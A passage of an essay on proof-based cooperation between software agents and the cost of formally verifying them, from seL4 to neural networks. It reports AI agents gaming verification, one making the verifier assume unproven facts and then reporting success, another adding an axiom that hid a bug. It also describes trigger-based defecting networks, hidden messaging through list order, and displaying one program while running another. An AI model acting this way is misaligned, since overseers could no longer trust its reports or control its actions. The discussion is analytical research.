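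Some stronger systems are easier to reason about. Freund and Pakhomov extend PA with a "slow consistency" statement, a weakened form of the claim that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove this statement, so the new system is stronger than PA. But PA can prove that the new system has no contradiction of at most n symbols, and the length of these proofs is polynomial in n. A PrudentBot that uses PA could therefore handle an opponent with this system by enlarging its second budget, at least for the test itself. The proof length needed depends on which extra axioms the opponent has, not just on whether it has any. Designers can avoid this problem by agreeing on one standard system.

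### Ways around the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss one of several attempts to get around the Löbian obstacle, in which each successor has a weaker system than its builder's. The first agent has an axiom that the second agent's system is reliable, the second has one about the third's, and so on, so no agent has to trust its own system. The designer can choose the length of this sequence, but it eventually ends, and each agent can prove less than the one before.

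The decline in proof strength can also affect matches with other agents. A PrudentBot whose second test uses PA+3 defects against a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+3, because PA+3 cannot prove that this FairBot defects against DefectBot. The same PrudentBot cooperates with a later version of FairBot that searches in PA+2. An update that changes only the strength of the proof system can therefore raise each owner's payoff from 1 to 2.

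Removing the decline altogether is dangerous. In what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox, an agent must press a button at some time but doesn't care when. If it could fully trust an identical successor, it could conclude that the successor would get the button pressed, and leave the task to it. If every successor reasoned the same way, none would ever press the button.

Another approach replaces proof with probability. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz, showed that a system can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities with almost perfect accuracy. If it gives a sentence a probability strictly between a and b, it gives probability 1 to the statement that it does so. Exact self-knowledge is impossible because of sentences such as "the system gives this sentence a probability below one half".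 If the probability were below one half, the sentence would be true, and a system with exact self-knowledge would have to give it probability 1. If the probability were one half or more, the sentence would be false, and the system would have to give it probability 0. The approximate system avoids the contradiction by giving the sentence a probability of exactly one half while remaining uncertain whether its own probability is slightly below that.

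The result is inexact, and it establishes only that suitable probabilities exist, without giving an algorithm to compute them. It also concerns the probabilities the system assigns to statements about its own probabilities, so it does not by itself justify an agent's trust in a successor. An agent that cooperated whenever its opponent seemed likely enough to cooperate would lose FairBot's guarantee of never getting 0.

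*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, does provide an algorithm, which treats probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements. It adjusts the prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In the long run, the algorithm learns to treat its future probabilities as reliable. It also comes to assign high probability to the claim that its proof system has no contradiction shorter than a given bound, even if the bound grows very quickly as the algorithm runs. PrudentBot(k) may be unable to prove this kind of claim within its budget.

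The guarantees hold only in the limit, so they do not establish how good the probabilities are after any particular amount of computation. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Two agents in a one-shot game need an answer by the time they act, and their owners cannot infer from the theorem whether that answer will be reliable.

### Why FairBot does not need to trust its proof system

Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate and that an agent cannot prove its own system sound. The two cases differ in why we expect □P → P to be true.

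For two FairBots, P is "both programs cooperate". A proof of P makes P true, because both programs act on it. PA can therefore prove □P → P from the programs' code, without assuming that PA is reliable.

For the agent approving a successor, P is "this payment is safe". Finding a proof of P does not make the payment safe. The only general reason to believe □P → P is that PA proves only true statements, and PA cannot prove that about itself. If PA could prove □P → P for every payment, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every payment was safe, including the dangerous ones.

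FairBot never has to prove that its proof system is sound. Critch and colleagues use soundness to show that FairBot cannot be exploited, but not to show that two FairBots cooperate. FairBot's owner does have to trust the proof system, but against opponents that always finish running, the owner of FairBot(k) needs to trust only that the system is consistent.

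## Verifying an agent written as ordinary software

Unlike FairBot, an agent that schedules deliveries or trades shares may have thousands of lines of code in a language such as C, and it needs an operating system and a processor to run. Engineers have proved theorems about real programs of this size and recorded how much work the proofs took.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of the system that has full control of the hardware. A bug in a kernel can damage anything else on the machine. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe how they proved that seL4's C code does only what its specification allows.

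1. They wrote an abstract specification, which describes what each kernel operation does but not how.
2. They wrote a detailed design as a working prototype in the programming language Haskell. A translator turned it into definitions for Isabelle, a program that helps people write proofs and checks them.
3. They defined mathematically what C code does, since a proof about C needs an exact account of how each statement changes the computer's memory.
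4. They proved that the design does only what the specification allows, then that the C code does only what the design allows.
5. They updated the proofs whenever the kernel changed.

The table gives the effort in person-years, each of which is one person's work for a year.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Specification and translated design | 0.5 |
| Proof that the design meets the specification | 8 |
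| Proof that the C code matches the design | 3 |
| General tools, libraries and language definitions | 9 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The total comes to $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues estimated that a team using the same methods on a new kernel would need 8 person-years, or $127 per line, because the tools now exist. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, also gives a figure of around 25 person-years, which includes exploratory work and models it later dropped.

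*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and that its original proofs have some 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 23 for each line of C. Much of the Isabelle concerns invariants, conditions that must hold before and after every operation. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the first of the two proofs.

According to *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper about an operating system built on seL4, the effort of verifying software grows with the square of its specification's size. If so, verifying ten independent modules, each with a tenth of the specification, would take a tenth of the effort of verifying them as one program. The designer of a cooperating agent therefore has good reason to keep the code that decides whether to cooperate small and separate from the rest.

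Once the main proof existed, further results took less work. Klein and colleagues needed only 7.4 person-months to prove that programs running on seL4 cannot modify data without permission. They proved this for the abstract specification, and the existing proofs extended the result to the C code. They estimate that working directly on the C code would have taken about ten times as long. An engineer could similarly prove that a short model of an agent keeps a promise to cooperate, then rely on a proof that the code follows the model.

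### The cost of later changes

Changing verified code means repairing its proof. The effort required depends more on how many invariants the change affects than on how large the change is, as Klein and colleagues' examples show.

| Change to seL4 | Effort to write it | Effort to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | 1 day | less than a quarter of a person-month |
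| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities, affecting less than 5% of the code | not given | about 1 person-year |

Reply capabilities are single-use permissions to answer a message. The kernel creates and deletes them while it handles messages, but earlier proofs relied on strict conditions for creating and deleting any permission. The team had to prove that these conditions still held in many new places, and found that some of the conditions did not.

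Suppose an agent's owner installs an update before repairing the proof. Other FairBots that meet the agent then have no proof that the new version cooperates, so they defect. Each owner gets 1 instead of 2, even if the update had nothing to do with cooperation. Keeping the old version until the proof is repaired avoids this loss but delays the update.

### The CompCert compiler

A proof about C code does not cover mistakes by the compiler, the program that translates C into instructions for the processor. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translations are correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof language Coq, now called Rocq. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* divides the lines into about 6,000 for the compiler, 4,000 that define the languages involved, and 32,000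 of proof.

The seL4 team solved the same problem differently, by proving that the kernel's machine code matches its C code. The proof took about 2 more person-years, and it means nobody has to trust the compiler. An agent's developers could use either method.

### What the proofs leave out

According to Klein and colleagues, seL4's trusted base still includes its hand-written assembly code, start-up code and cache management, as well as the hardware.

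In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that run across several computers, to look for errors that the proofs had missed. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. According to passages that Faria (2017) quotes in a mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, the bugs were where verified parts met unverified ones, in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the "shim layer", which connects a verified program to the operating system. In more than eight months of work, the researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, though they looked specifically for them.

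The proofs therefore did what they were supposed to do, but they covered less than a user might assume. A recent example has problems in both the specification and the trusted base. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI system translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for files under one gigabyte. A "compressor" that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so the theorem alone does not show that the program compresses anything. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a verified version of zlib with large numbers of unusual inputs. The attack exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program relies on.

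*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI systems wrote and verified in SPARK, a language designed for proofs. One program had a specification error of a kind that would be especially dangerous between agents. It swapped two values when computing an encryption key, but passed every proof because nobody had specified their order. It failed only when it exchanged encrypted data with an independently written program. Two copies would have computed the same wrong key and decrypted each other's data without any problem. Similarly, testing an agent against its own copy can miss a misreading of the specification.

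### What "cooperates" has to mean

Programmers who write a kernel or compiler have a fairly clear idea of what it should do. For FairBot, "returns C against this opponent" is enough of a specification, but cooperation has no standard definition outside games with two labeled moves.

Suppose two delivery companies share a loading dock. Every morning, each company's scheduling program sends the dock a list of its trucks, each labeled "urgent" or "ordinary", and the dock loads urgent trucks first. If both programs label accurately, each company gets a payoff of 2. If both label every truck urgent, the labels are useless and each company gets 1. If only one does, its company gets 3 and the other gets 0.

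An obvious way to specify cooperation is to require that the program label a truck urgent only if it is urgent. Proving this requires a definition of "urgent", perhaps carrying an order due by 10 a.m. But a company that can edit the deadlines in its own database could make every truck count as urgent while its program followed the rule. The definition should therefore use something the company cannot change alone, such as orders signed by customers.

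The specification also has to cover everything the program might read or do. FairBot's opponent receives only FairBot's code, whereas a scheduling program also reads orders, a clock and messages from the dock. It could gain an advantage without mislabeling anything, for instance by dividing one load among three trucks to get more places in the queue. And a program that crashes before sending its list has not mislabeled any trucks, so the rule has to require a list as well. A better version might read:

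```
For every set of signed orders and every series of messages from the dock:
    the program sends exactly one list by 6 a.m.
    the list has no more trucks than the orders need
    a truck is "urgent" only if it carries a signed order due by 10 a.m.
```

This still has a loophole, because the company can put one urgent parcel on every truck. Its program would then have a valid proof of "cooperation", and an honest competitor that relied on the proof would get 0. A specification can also be too strict. If a truck breaks down at 5 a.m., an honest program may need to send a corrected list, which this version forbids. Such a program does not meet the specification, so an opponent that demands a proof defects, and both companies get 1.

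Even simple requirements need many definitions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its collection of verification tasks with a bank ledger. To state that a new account has a balance of zero, it first defines accounts, balances and the ledger, and specifies the inputs and outputs of three operations. A program could satisfy that statement and still empty every other account whenever it opened a new one, so another specification is needed to rule this out.

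A designer can at least keep most of this work separate from the reasoning about proofs. Suppose each scheduling program has an honest mode and an exaggerating mode, and a small module uses FairBot's rule to choose between them. Engineers can prove, without mentioning any opponent, that the honest mode meets the specification. Bounded Löb's theorem then applies to the statement "both programs meet the specification", just as it applies to the statement that two FairBots cooperate.

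The budget now has to cover the proofs about the honest modes as well as the reasoning about the modules. For a program like seL4, these proofs could be very long. Its 200,000 lines of Isabelle are instructions for constructing a proof, which would be longer still if every logical step were written out.

### AI systems that write proofs

People spent most of seL4's 22.7 person-years on proofs and the tools for writing them. AI systems now do much of this kind of work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine language models could write programs that meet formal specifications and prove that they do. The specifications were in Dafny, Verus (which is for Rust programs) and Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to automatic solvers, while Lean proofs usually need more explicit steps. The table gives the share of tasks that at least one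 model solved. It includes tasks from two earlier collections, Verina and CLEVER (a Lean version of the programming problems in HumanEval).

| Tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks in the main comparison | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Verina | 87% | 47% | 25% |
| HumanEval (CLEVER in Lean) | 93% | 26% | 8% |

The best single model solved 68% of the tasks in Dafny, 31% in Verus and 18% in Lean. Most tasks involved a single function.

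Newer systems have done much better on some tests. *WybeCoder* (2026) raised the success rate on Verina from 15% to 55% with small computing budgets, by combining automatic solvers with proofs written by AI agents. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, which asks for missing proofs in existing Lean projects. One configuration that solved all 100 dropped to 89 under a stricter count that excluded proofs using disallowed axioms.

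Proving code correct can still be much harder than writing it. VeriContest, published in May 2026, is a set of 946 competition problems in Rust. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) cites the original results, in which GPT-5.5 succeeded on 92% of the problems at writing code from a description but on only 14% at proving given code correct. The paper presents a newer verifier aimed at solving the benchmark, so 14% is best read as a starting point.

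Programs with many interdependent parts are even harder to verify. Ye and colleagues tested agents on 43 such projects. The best agent, which had to write the code as well as prove it correct, fully solved 27 of them. Ten projects remained unsolved by any agent, mainly because their specifications covered several modules at once and the agents tried to prove each module separately.

With human guidance, AI agents have verified an entire operating-system kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel. They started without a framework and finished in 102 days. If both worked on it throughout, the project took a little over half a person-year, not counting the cost of running the agents.

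| | seL4 | CompCert | xv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,700 | about 6,000 | 6,657 |
| Lines of specification and proof | 200,000 | 36,000 | 1.6 million |
| Lines of proof material per line of code | 23 | 6 | 240 |
| Reported time | 20.5 person-years, excluding the kernel | about 3 person-years, including the compiler | 102 days |

The three theorems are different, so the columns don't strictly compare the methods. The xv6 proof covers the kernel's machine code, running on several processor cores at once, and a small set of commands typed by a user. It is also much longer, partly because the agents spelled out steps that human authors would have left to automatic tools. The length matters little to people, since Rocq checks the proof and nobody has to read it, but it would matter for a FairBot with a limited budget.

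AI agents also make it easier to change verified software. Recompiling xv6 after even a small edit can move instructions and addresses throughout the machine code, which breaks many proofs. Each time this happened, an agent repaired them within several hours. Changes to the specifications took much longer, because the researchers often discovered one missing condition at a time.

### Deciding what to prove

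Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to supply most of the ideas that organized the proof. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Without guidance, the agents described the file system in terms of individual blocks on the disk, and the specifications became too long to work with. The agents could finish after the researchers made them define files and directories first.

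The researchers learned of one error in a specification only near the end, when they asked whether all the projects were finished. The agents had proved that the file system recovers after a crash, but the theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it established nothing about recovering a user's files. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full.

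By design, the final theorem restricts what the system may print but does not require it to print anything. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to confirm that it responds. For the scheduling programs, such a theorem could rule out false labels but not guarantee that a list ever arrives.

Agents may also weaken a check instead of passing it. When Philipp's agent could not complete some proofs, it made the verifier assume the missing facts, then reported success. One of the xv6 agents added an axiom that hid a bug the agent had not noticed. An automatic check can reject unauthorized axioms, but it cannot detect when a permitted specification fails to express what people want. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. Those errors were accidental, but someone who wants to exploit an opponent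 has a reason to look for such errors.

Philipp estimates that AI reduced the cost of human supervision by a factor of 20 to 40 compared with verification by hand, though the figure rests on one rough comparison. People still had to compare the specifications with the published standards. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) similarly says that generative AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce, but "it has not, by itself, changed the cost of trusting them."

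Reusing a specification spreads out the work of getting it right. Theorem Labs reports in *lf-lean* that AI translated 1,276 textbook statements from Rocq to Lean with about 2 person-days of human work, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. One definition of correctness covered the whole task, because every translation had to preserve the original's meaning. The operator of a loading dock could likewise publish one definition of honest scheduling for all its customers. Companies would not have to negotiate a new definition with each competitor, but they could all exploit any loophole in the shared one, such as putting an urgent parcel on every truck.

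## Verifying an agent that is a neural network

Duclaux and colleagues count a neural network's weights as a program that a player could submit. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how today's most capable AI agents behave. The code that runs a network is short and ordinary, so engineers could verify it as they verified seL4 or xv6. That proof would show that the computer multiplies and adds the weights correctly, but it would not show whether the agent cooperates, because that depends on the weights themselves.

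### What a prover lacks

Programmers divide code into parts that each have a purpose. The seL4 team could state invariants because its members knew why their code worked. Training instead adjusts millions or billions of weights until the network does well on examples, and nobody writes down what any weight is for. A prover therefore has no invariants to start from.

The inputs are also hard to define. The phrase "every set of signed orders" is precise because a signature check determines what counts as a signed order, but no formula picks out every photograph of a damaged parcel or every message that asks an agent to lie. For language models, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026), researchers still lack a mathematical model that adequately describes texts and the changes of meaning between them. Most verification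 work therefore proves only that small changes to a single example with a known answer leave the network's answer the same.

A claim about a single known input is easier to prove, because the proof can follow the network's arithmetic. FairBot needs only a proof of this kind, showing what its opponent does when given FairBot's code. But a language model with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion multiplications and additions for each word or piece of a word. At ten symbols per operation, a proof covering just the first word would be more than a trillion symbols long. A working agent also receives other inputs, so its opponent needs a result that covers a range of them.

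### Bounding a network with two neurons

In many networks, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This rule is called ReLU. Suppose a delivery company's scheduling program uses a tiny ReLU network to choose between its honest mode and its exaggerating mode. The input x measures how far the day's orders are above or below average, on a scale from −1 to 1.

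```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, -x)
y = 1.5 - a - b
```

The program is honest if y is positive. To prove that it is honest on every possible day, a verifier can proceed as follows.

1. Bound each neuron. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1.
2. Combine the bounds. The lowest value they allow for y is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, so the proof fails. But no day produces this value, because a is 1 only when x is 1, and b is 1 only when x is −1.
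3. Split into two cases. If x is at least 0, then b = 0 and y = 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. If x is below 0, then a = 0 and y = 1.5 + x, which is also at least 0.5. The program is honest in both cases.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that bounds like those in step 2 can be much too wide. Tracking how each neuron depends on the input gives tighter bounds. For x between −1 and 1, a is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and b is never above the line (1 − x)/2. These lines add up to 1, so y is at least 0.5, and no split is needed. In larger networks, bounds found this way are still somewhat too wide, and the leading tools split cases when the bounds do not settle the question.

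An influential earlier method, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex lets a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex must split some neurons into cases to guarantee that it finishes, but can often finish without doing so.

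### How hard the problem is in general

Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem itself is hard. Given a ReLU network and linear limits on its inputs and outputs, deciding whether any permitted input produces an output within the limits is NP-complete. Neurons can compute the "and", "or" and "not" of a logic puzzle, so a method that decided this quickly for every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

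The theorem concerns the worst case, and many networks are far easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification tools. One set of problems consisted of 100 networks that encode random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. Another set used ACAS Xu, a family of 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified these networks, some properties took days to check and other checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems in this set within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

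A single input on which a network defects proves that it sometimes defects, and anyone can check that input by running the network. A network that always cooperates may have no comparably short proof that it does. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are right, then because deciding whether a defecting input exists is NP-complete, no proof system has reasonably short proofs of all true guarantees of cooperation. A company could therefore own a network that always cooperates and be unable to provide a proof short enough for FairBot to check.

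The company can avoid this by training a network that is easy to verify, but that network may be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers that a researcher trained for this purpose. One classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

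### The scale of current verification

α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in the 2026 competition, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), either by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. The table gives its results on some of the problem sets.

| Network | Weights | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | same class for a range of similar sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 |
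| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | suitable turn advice over ranges of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | same label after tiny changes to an image | 123 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | same label after tiny changes to an image | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | same label after changes to selected pixels | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16 was also the largest network in the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The perfect score for VGG-16 is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because the set has only 18 problems and some of them change only a single pixel.

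The vision transformers are a better guide to language models, which are also transformers. To make them verifiable, their designers cut them to two or three layers and replaced a standard component. α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the designers had removed nearly all the problems with known violations, so false reports of proofs could go undetected.

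Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from 2024, has about 500 times as many weights as VGG-16 and about a million times as many as these transformers. Some newer open models have around a trillion weights. Language models also feed each word they produce back in as input, so a proof about a whole reply has to cover many passes through the network. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* predicts that verification of individual properties will eventually work on models with billions of weights, but says the main methods work only on small networks so far.

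The sentence classifier is the closest example in the table to verifying language processing, but most of that processing happens outside the proof. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The tools check only the small network that classifies those numbers, and only within a box drawn around several rewordings of a sentence. A rewording that falls outside the box has no guarantee. Even inside the boxes, the tools found violations in 662 of the 1,080 problems.

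FairBot also could not accept these results as proofs. The competition requires a tool to supply a violating input when it finds one, but not a proof when it reports that none exists. Ladner and colleagues call such proofs a longer-term goal. Until tools supply them, anyone relying on a result has to trust the tool. The organizers marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect, a count that includes missing counterexamples. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no incorrect answers, although two researchers created it in two months using Claude Code to write the software.

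Rounding also creates a gap between the proof and the running network. Many tools model the network with exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and different software may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounded result. When an output is very close to the boundary between two decisions, the running network may make the opposite decision from the network in the proof. A specification can require a margin, such as y > 0.01 instead of y > 0, but someone must then prove that the rounding error never exceeds that margin.

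### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Some researchers settle for a limit on how often a language model fails. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks rigorous limits on the probability of rare unsafe outputs, whereas most earlier methods gave only estimates. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies that some models' answers withstand random changes to the input, "although to a limited extent".

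Random testing can show that a network rarely fails, but it protects poorly against an opponent who chooses the inputs. If a network behaves well on a million randomly chosen inputs, one can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in a million inputs of the same kind. But a dishonest company could train its network to defect only after reading a particular order number, then place that order on the morning of the match. Random tests would almost certainly miss this, and the other company would get 0.

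### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Networks may be hard to verify because they lack stated structure, and one remedy is to discover that structure after training. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) used it to prove that single-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of K numbers achieve at least a certain accuracy.

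The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy, but its length grows exponentially with the list length K. If each number is between 0 and 63, there are about 17 million lists of four numbers and 10¹⁸ lists of ten. A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the network works. One part of the network finds the largest number and another copies it to the output, so the proof can check each part separately without going through every list. But it has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so it may guarantee a much lower accuracy than the network has.

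Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a test of explanations, since a good explanation should yield a short proof of a strong guarantee.

Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle "compounding structureless errors". Weights contain small irregularities that no explanation accounts for. Suppose there are 100 of them, each able to shift the output by 0.01 in either direction. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel and total around 0.1. A proof has to allow for all the shifts being in the same direction, which gives a total of 1. Larger networks have more irregularities and more layers over which the errors can build up.

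One proposal is to replace worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behavior. This would not suit FairBot, because an opponent could train a network in which the errors do add up on one chosen input.

Progress since then has also come from very small networks. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, studied networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Five objects can be arranged in 120 ways, so there are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof took about a third of the time needed to check every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. An accuracy of 95% would be too low for a cooperating agent if its owner could choose which 5% of inputs it got wrong.

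### The dispute over proofs about advanced AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro nevertheless argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that AI safety should rest on proof, because even a superintelligent system cannot do what is mathematically impossible. Since they do not expect anyone to verify huge networks directly, they hope that AI systems will extract what a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove that the code meets its specification. People would then only need to trust a simple proof checker.

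*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader version with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that shows the AI system meets the specification in the model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof about the physical world is only a proof about a model of it. Engineers can model a bridge well, but the dangers that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve bodies and societies that nobody can model in enough detail. Even a perfect model would need precise data about the current state of the world. Specifying "harm" would involve the same complexity.

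One reply to Dickson's objection is that a model can be useful without being exact. If the model includes everything that could happen, a system that is safe in the model is also safe in reality, even if the model also includes many things that could not happen. Verifiers of control systems already reason this way about simple physics. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a contest for networks that control modeled physical systems, whereas VNN-COMP checks only a network's outputs, not their effects. But as the system becomes more complicated, a cautious model has to allow for more possibilities, eventually including disasters that no controller could prevent. The reply therefore answers Dickson's objection for keeping a car at a safe distance, but not for disease.

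Agents that play a program game may need to prove much less than either side has in mind. The claim "The program sends one list by 6 a.m." is about a digital message, so it depends on the physical world only through the clock and the computer. The claim "The parcels on this truck are urgently needed" depends on customers, warehouses and roads. Companies can often replace a commitment of the second kind with one of the first, for example by requiring a signed order, but the substitute has loopholes.

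The hope of extracting readable code from networks is harder to defend on present evidence. Nobody has a one-line definition of what a language model does. The compact proofs started from tasks whose correct answers can be defined in one line, and researchers still struggled to explain the weights completely.

### Letting a small program decide

The agent's designers can also leave the network unverified and have a small verified program decide whether to carry out each action the network proposes. For the scheduling agent, such a program could work as follows.

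```
Scheduler, given the opponent's code, the signed orders
and the network's proposed list:
    search for a proof that the opponent's list will be honest
    if the search succeeds:
        if the proposed list meets the specification of honesty: send it
        otherwise: send a plain list made directly from the orders
    if the search fails:
        label every truck "urgent"
```

The engineers have to prove that the program sends an honest list if its search succeeds, whatever list the network proposes. The network's weights do not appear in this proof. Two such schedulers can then cooperate by bounded Löb's theorem, as two FairBots do, while the network remains free to plan routes and loads. If the network proposes nothing usable, the program falls back on the plain list.

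This arrangement also lets the company retrain or replace the network without repairing any proof, and keep the weights secret, because the opponent needs to read only the small program. But the guarantee depends on the network being unable to bypass that program.

*Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) tested a similar division of labor, in which a language model proposed engineering designs and a fixed program certified them. The paper does not claim a formal proof of the program. Neither of the two models tested obtained a certificate for an impossible design when the program calculated the certified quantities itself, but both did when it accepted quantities that the model supplied. The scheduler should likewise read deadlines from the signed orders, not from the network's summary of them.

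The system certified designs for 44 of 50 achievable goals with Gemini but only 33 with Llama 3.3 70B, so the choice of network still affected how much work got done. A weak or badly trained network cannot break the scheduler's commitment, but the company may have to fall back on the plain list every morning.

What the program can promise depends on what it can check.

| Commitment | Can the small program guarantee it? |
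|---|---|
| Send exactly one list by 6 a.m. | Yes, by sending the plain list if the network is late |
| Call a truck urgent only if it carries a signed order due by 10 a.m. | Yes, by checking the orders |
| Pay the other company no less than an agreed amount | Yes, if the money is already set aside |
| Report damaged parcels truthfully from photographs | No, because only the network can interpret the photographs |
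| Give the other company honest advice | No, because no simple rule distinguishes honest text from misleading text |

A program that cannot guarantee a commitment can sometimes limit the harm if the commitment is broken. For example, it could allow at most three damage reports a day, so that a dishonest network gains little. It can also remove choices that the network does not need. If the network decides the sequence of trucks on the list, the network could use that sequence to pass hidden messages to another agent. The program can prevent this by sorting the list by order number.

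Commitments about advice, negotiation or good judgment are different, because the agent is useful for making choices that nobody can write a rule for. If the program lets the network make those choices, the opponent has no proof of how they will turn out. The company can keep the agent provably cooperative by forbidding them, but then the agent cannot do its job.

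## Showing that the code that was read is the code that acts

A proof that a company's scheduler will be honest protects a competitor only if that same scheduler sends the list. In a comment on *Proof of Collusion*, a forum essay about how AI systems might cooperate against people, Nisan Stiennon describes an AI system that could write a FairBot, show it to the other side as its own source code, wait for the other side to cooperate, and then defect using different code. Everything the other side had proved about the FairBot would be true, but the proofs would not cover the code that acted.

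### Deviations that nobody can see

Duclaux and colleagues formalize this objection. In their framework, each program receives a signal about its opponent, which may be the full code or much less. A player has undetectable deviations if they can always replace their program with one that gives the opponent the same signal but takes whatever action the player wants. Anyone who can display one program and run another can do this.

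If both players can deviate without being detected, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game. For the Prisoner's Dilemma without randomized choices, the proof takes a few lines.

1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and player 1's program cooperates.
2. Player 1 could submit a program that gives player 2's program the same signal but defects.
3. Player 2's program receives the same signal as before, so it takes the same action. Player 1 now gets 3 instead of 2 if that action is cooperation, or 1 instead of 0 if it is defection.
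4. Player 1 gains by switching, so the programs were not in equilibrium after all. In any equilibrium player 1's program must defect, and so must player 2's.
5. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, so mutual defection is the only outcome left.

Cooperation fails even if only one player can deviate unseen. By steps 1 to 4, that player still defects in equilibrium. The other player gets 0 by cooperating and could get at least 1 by submitting DefectBot, so they defect too. A company that makes its own code verifiable therefore gains nothing if its competitor can still swap programs.

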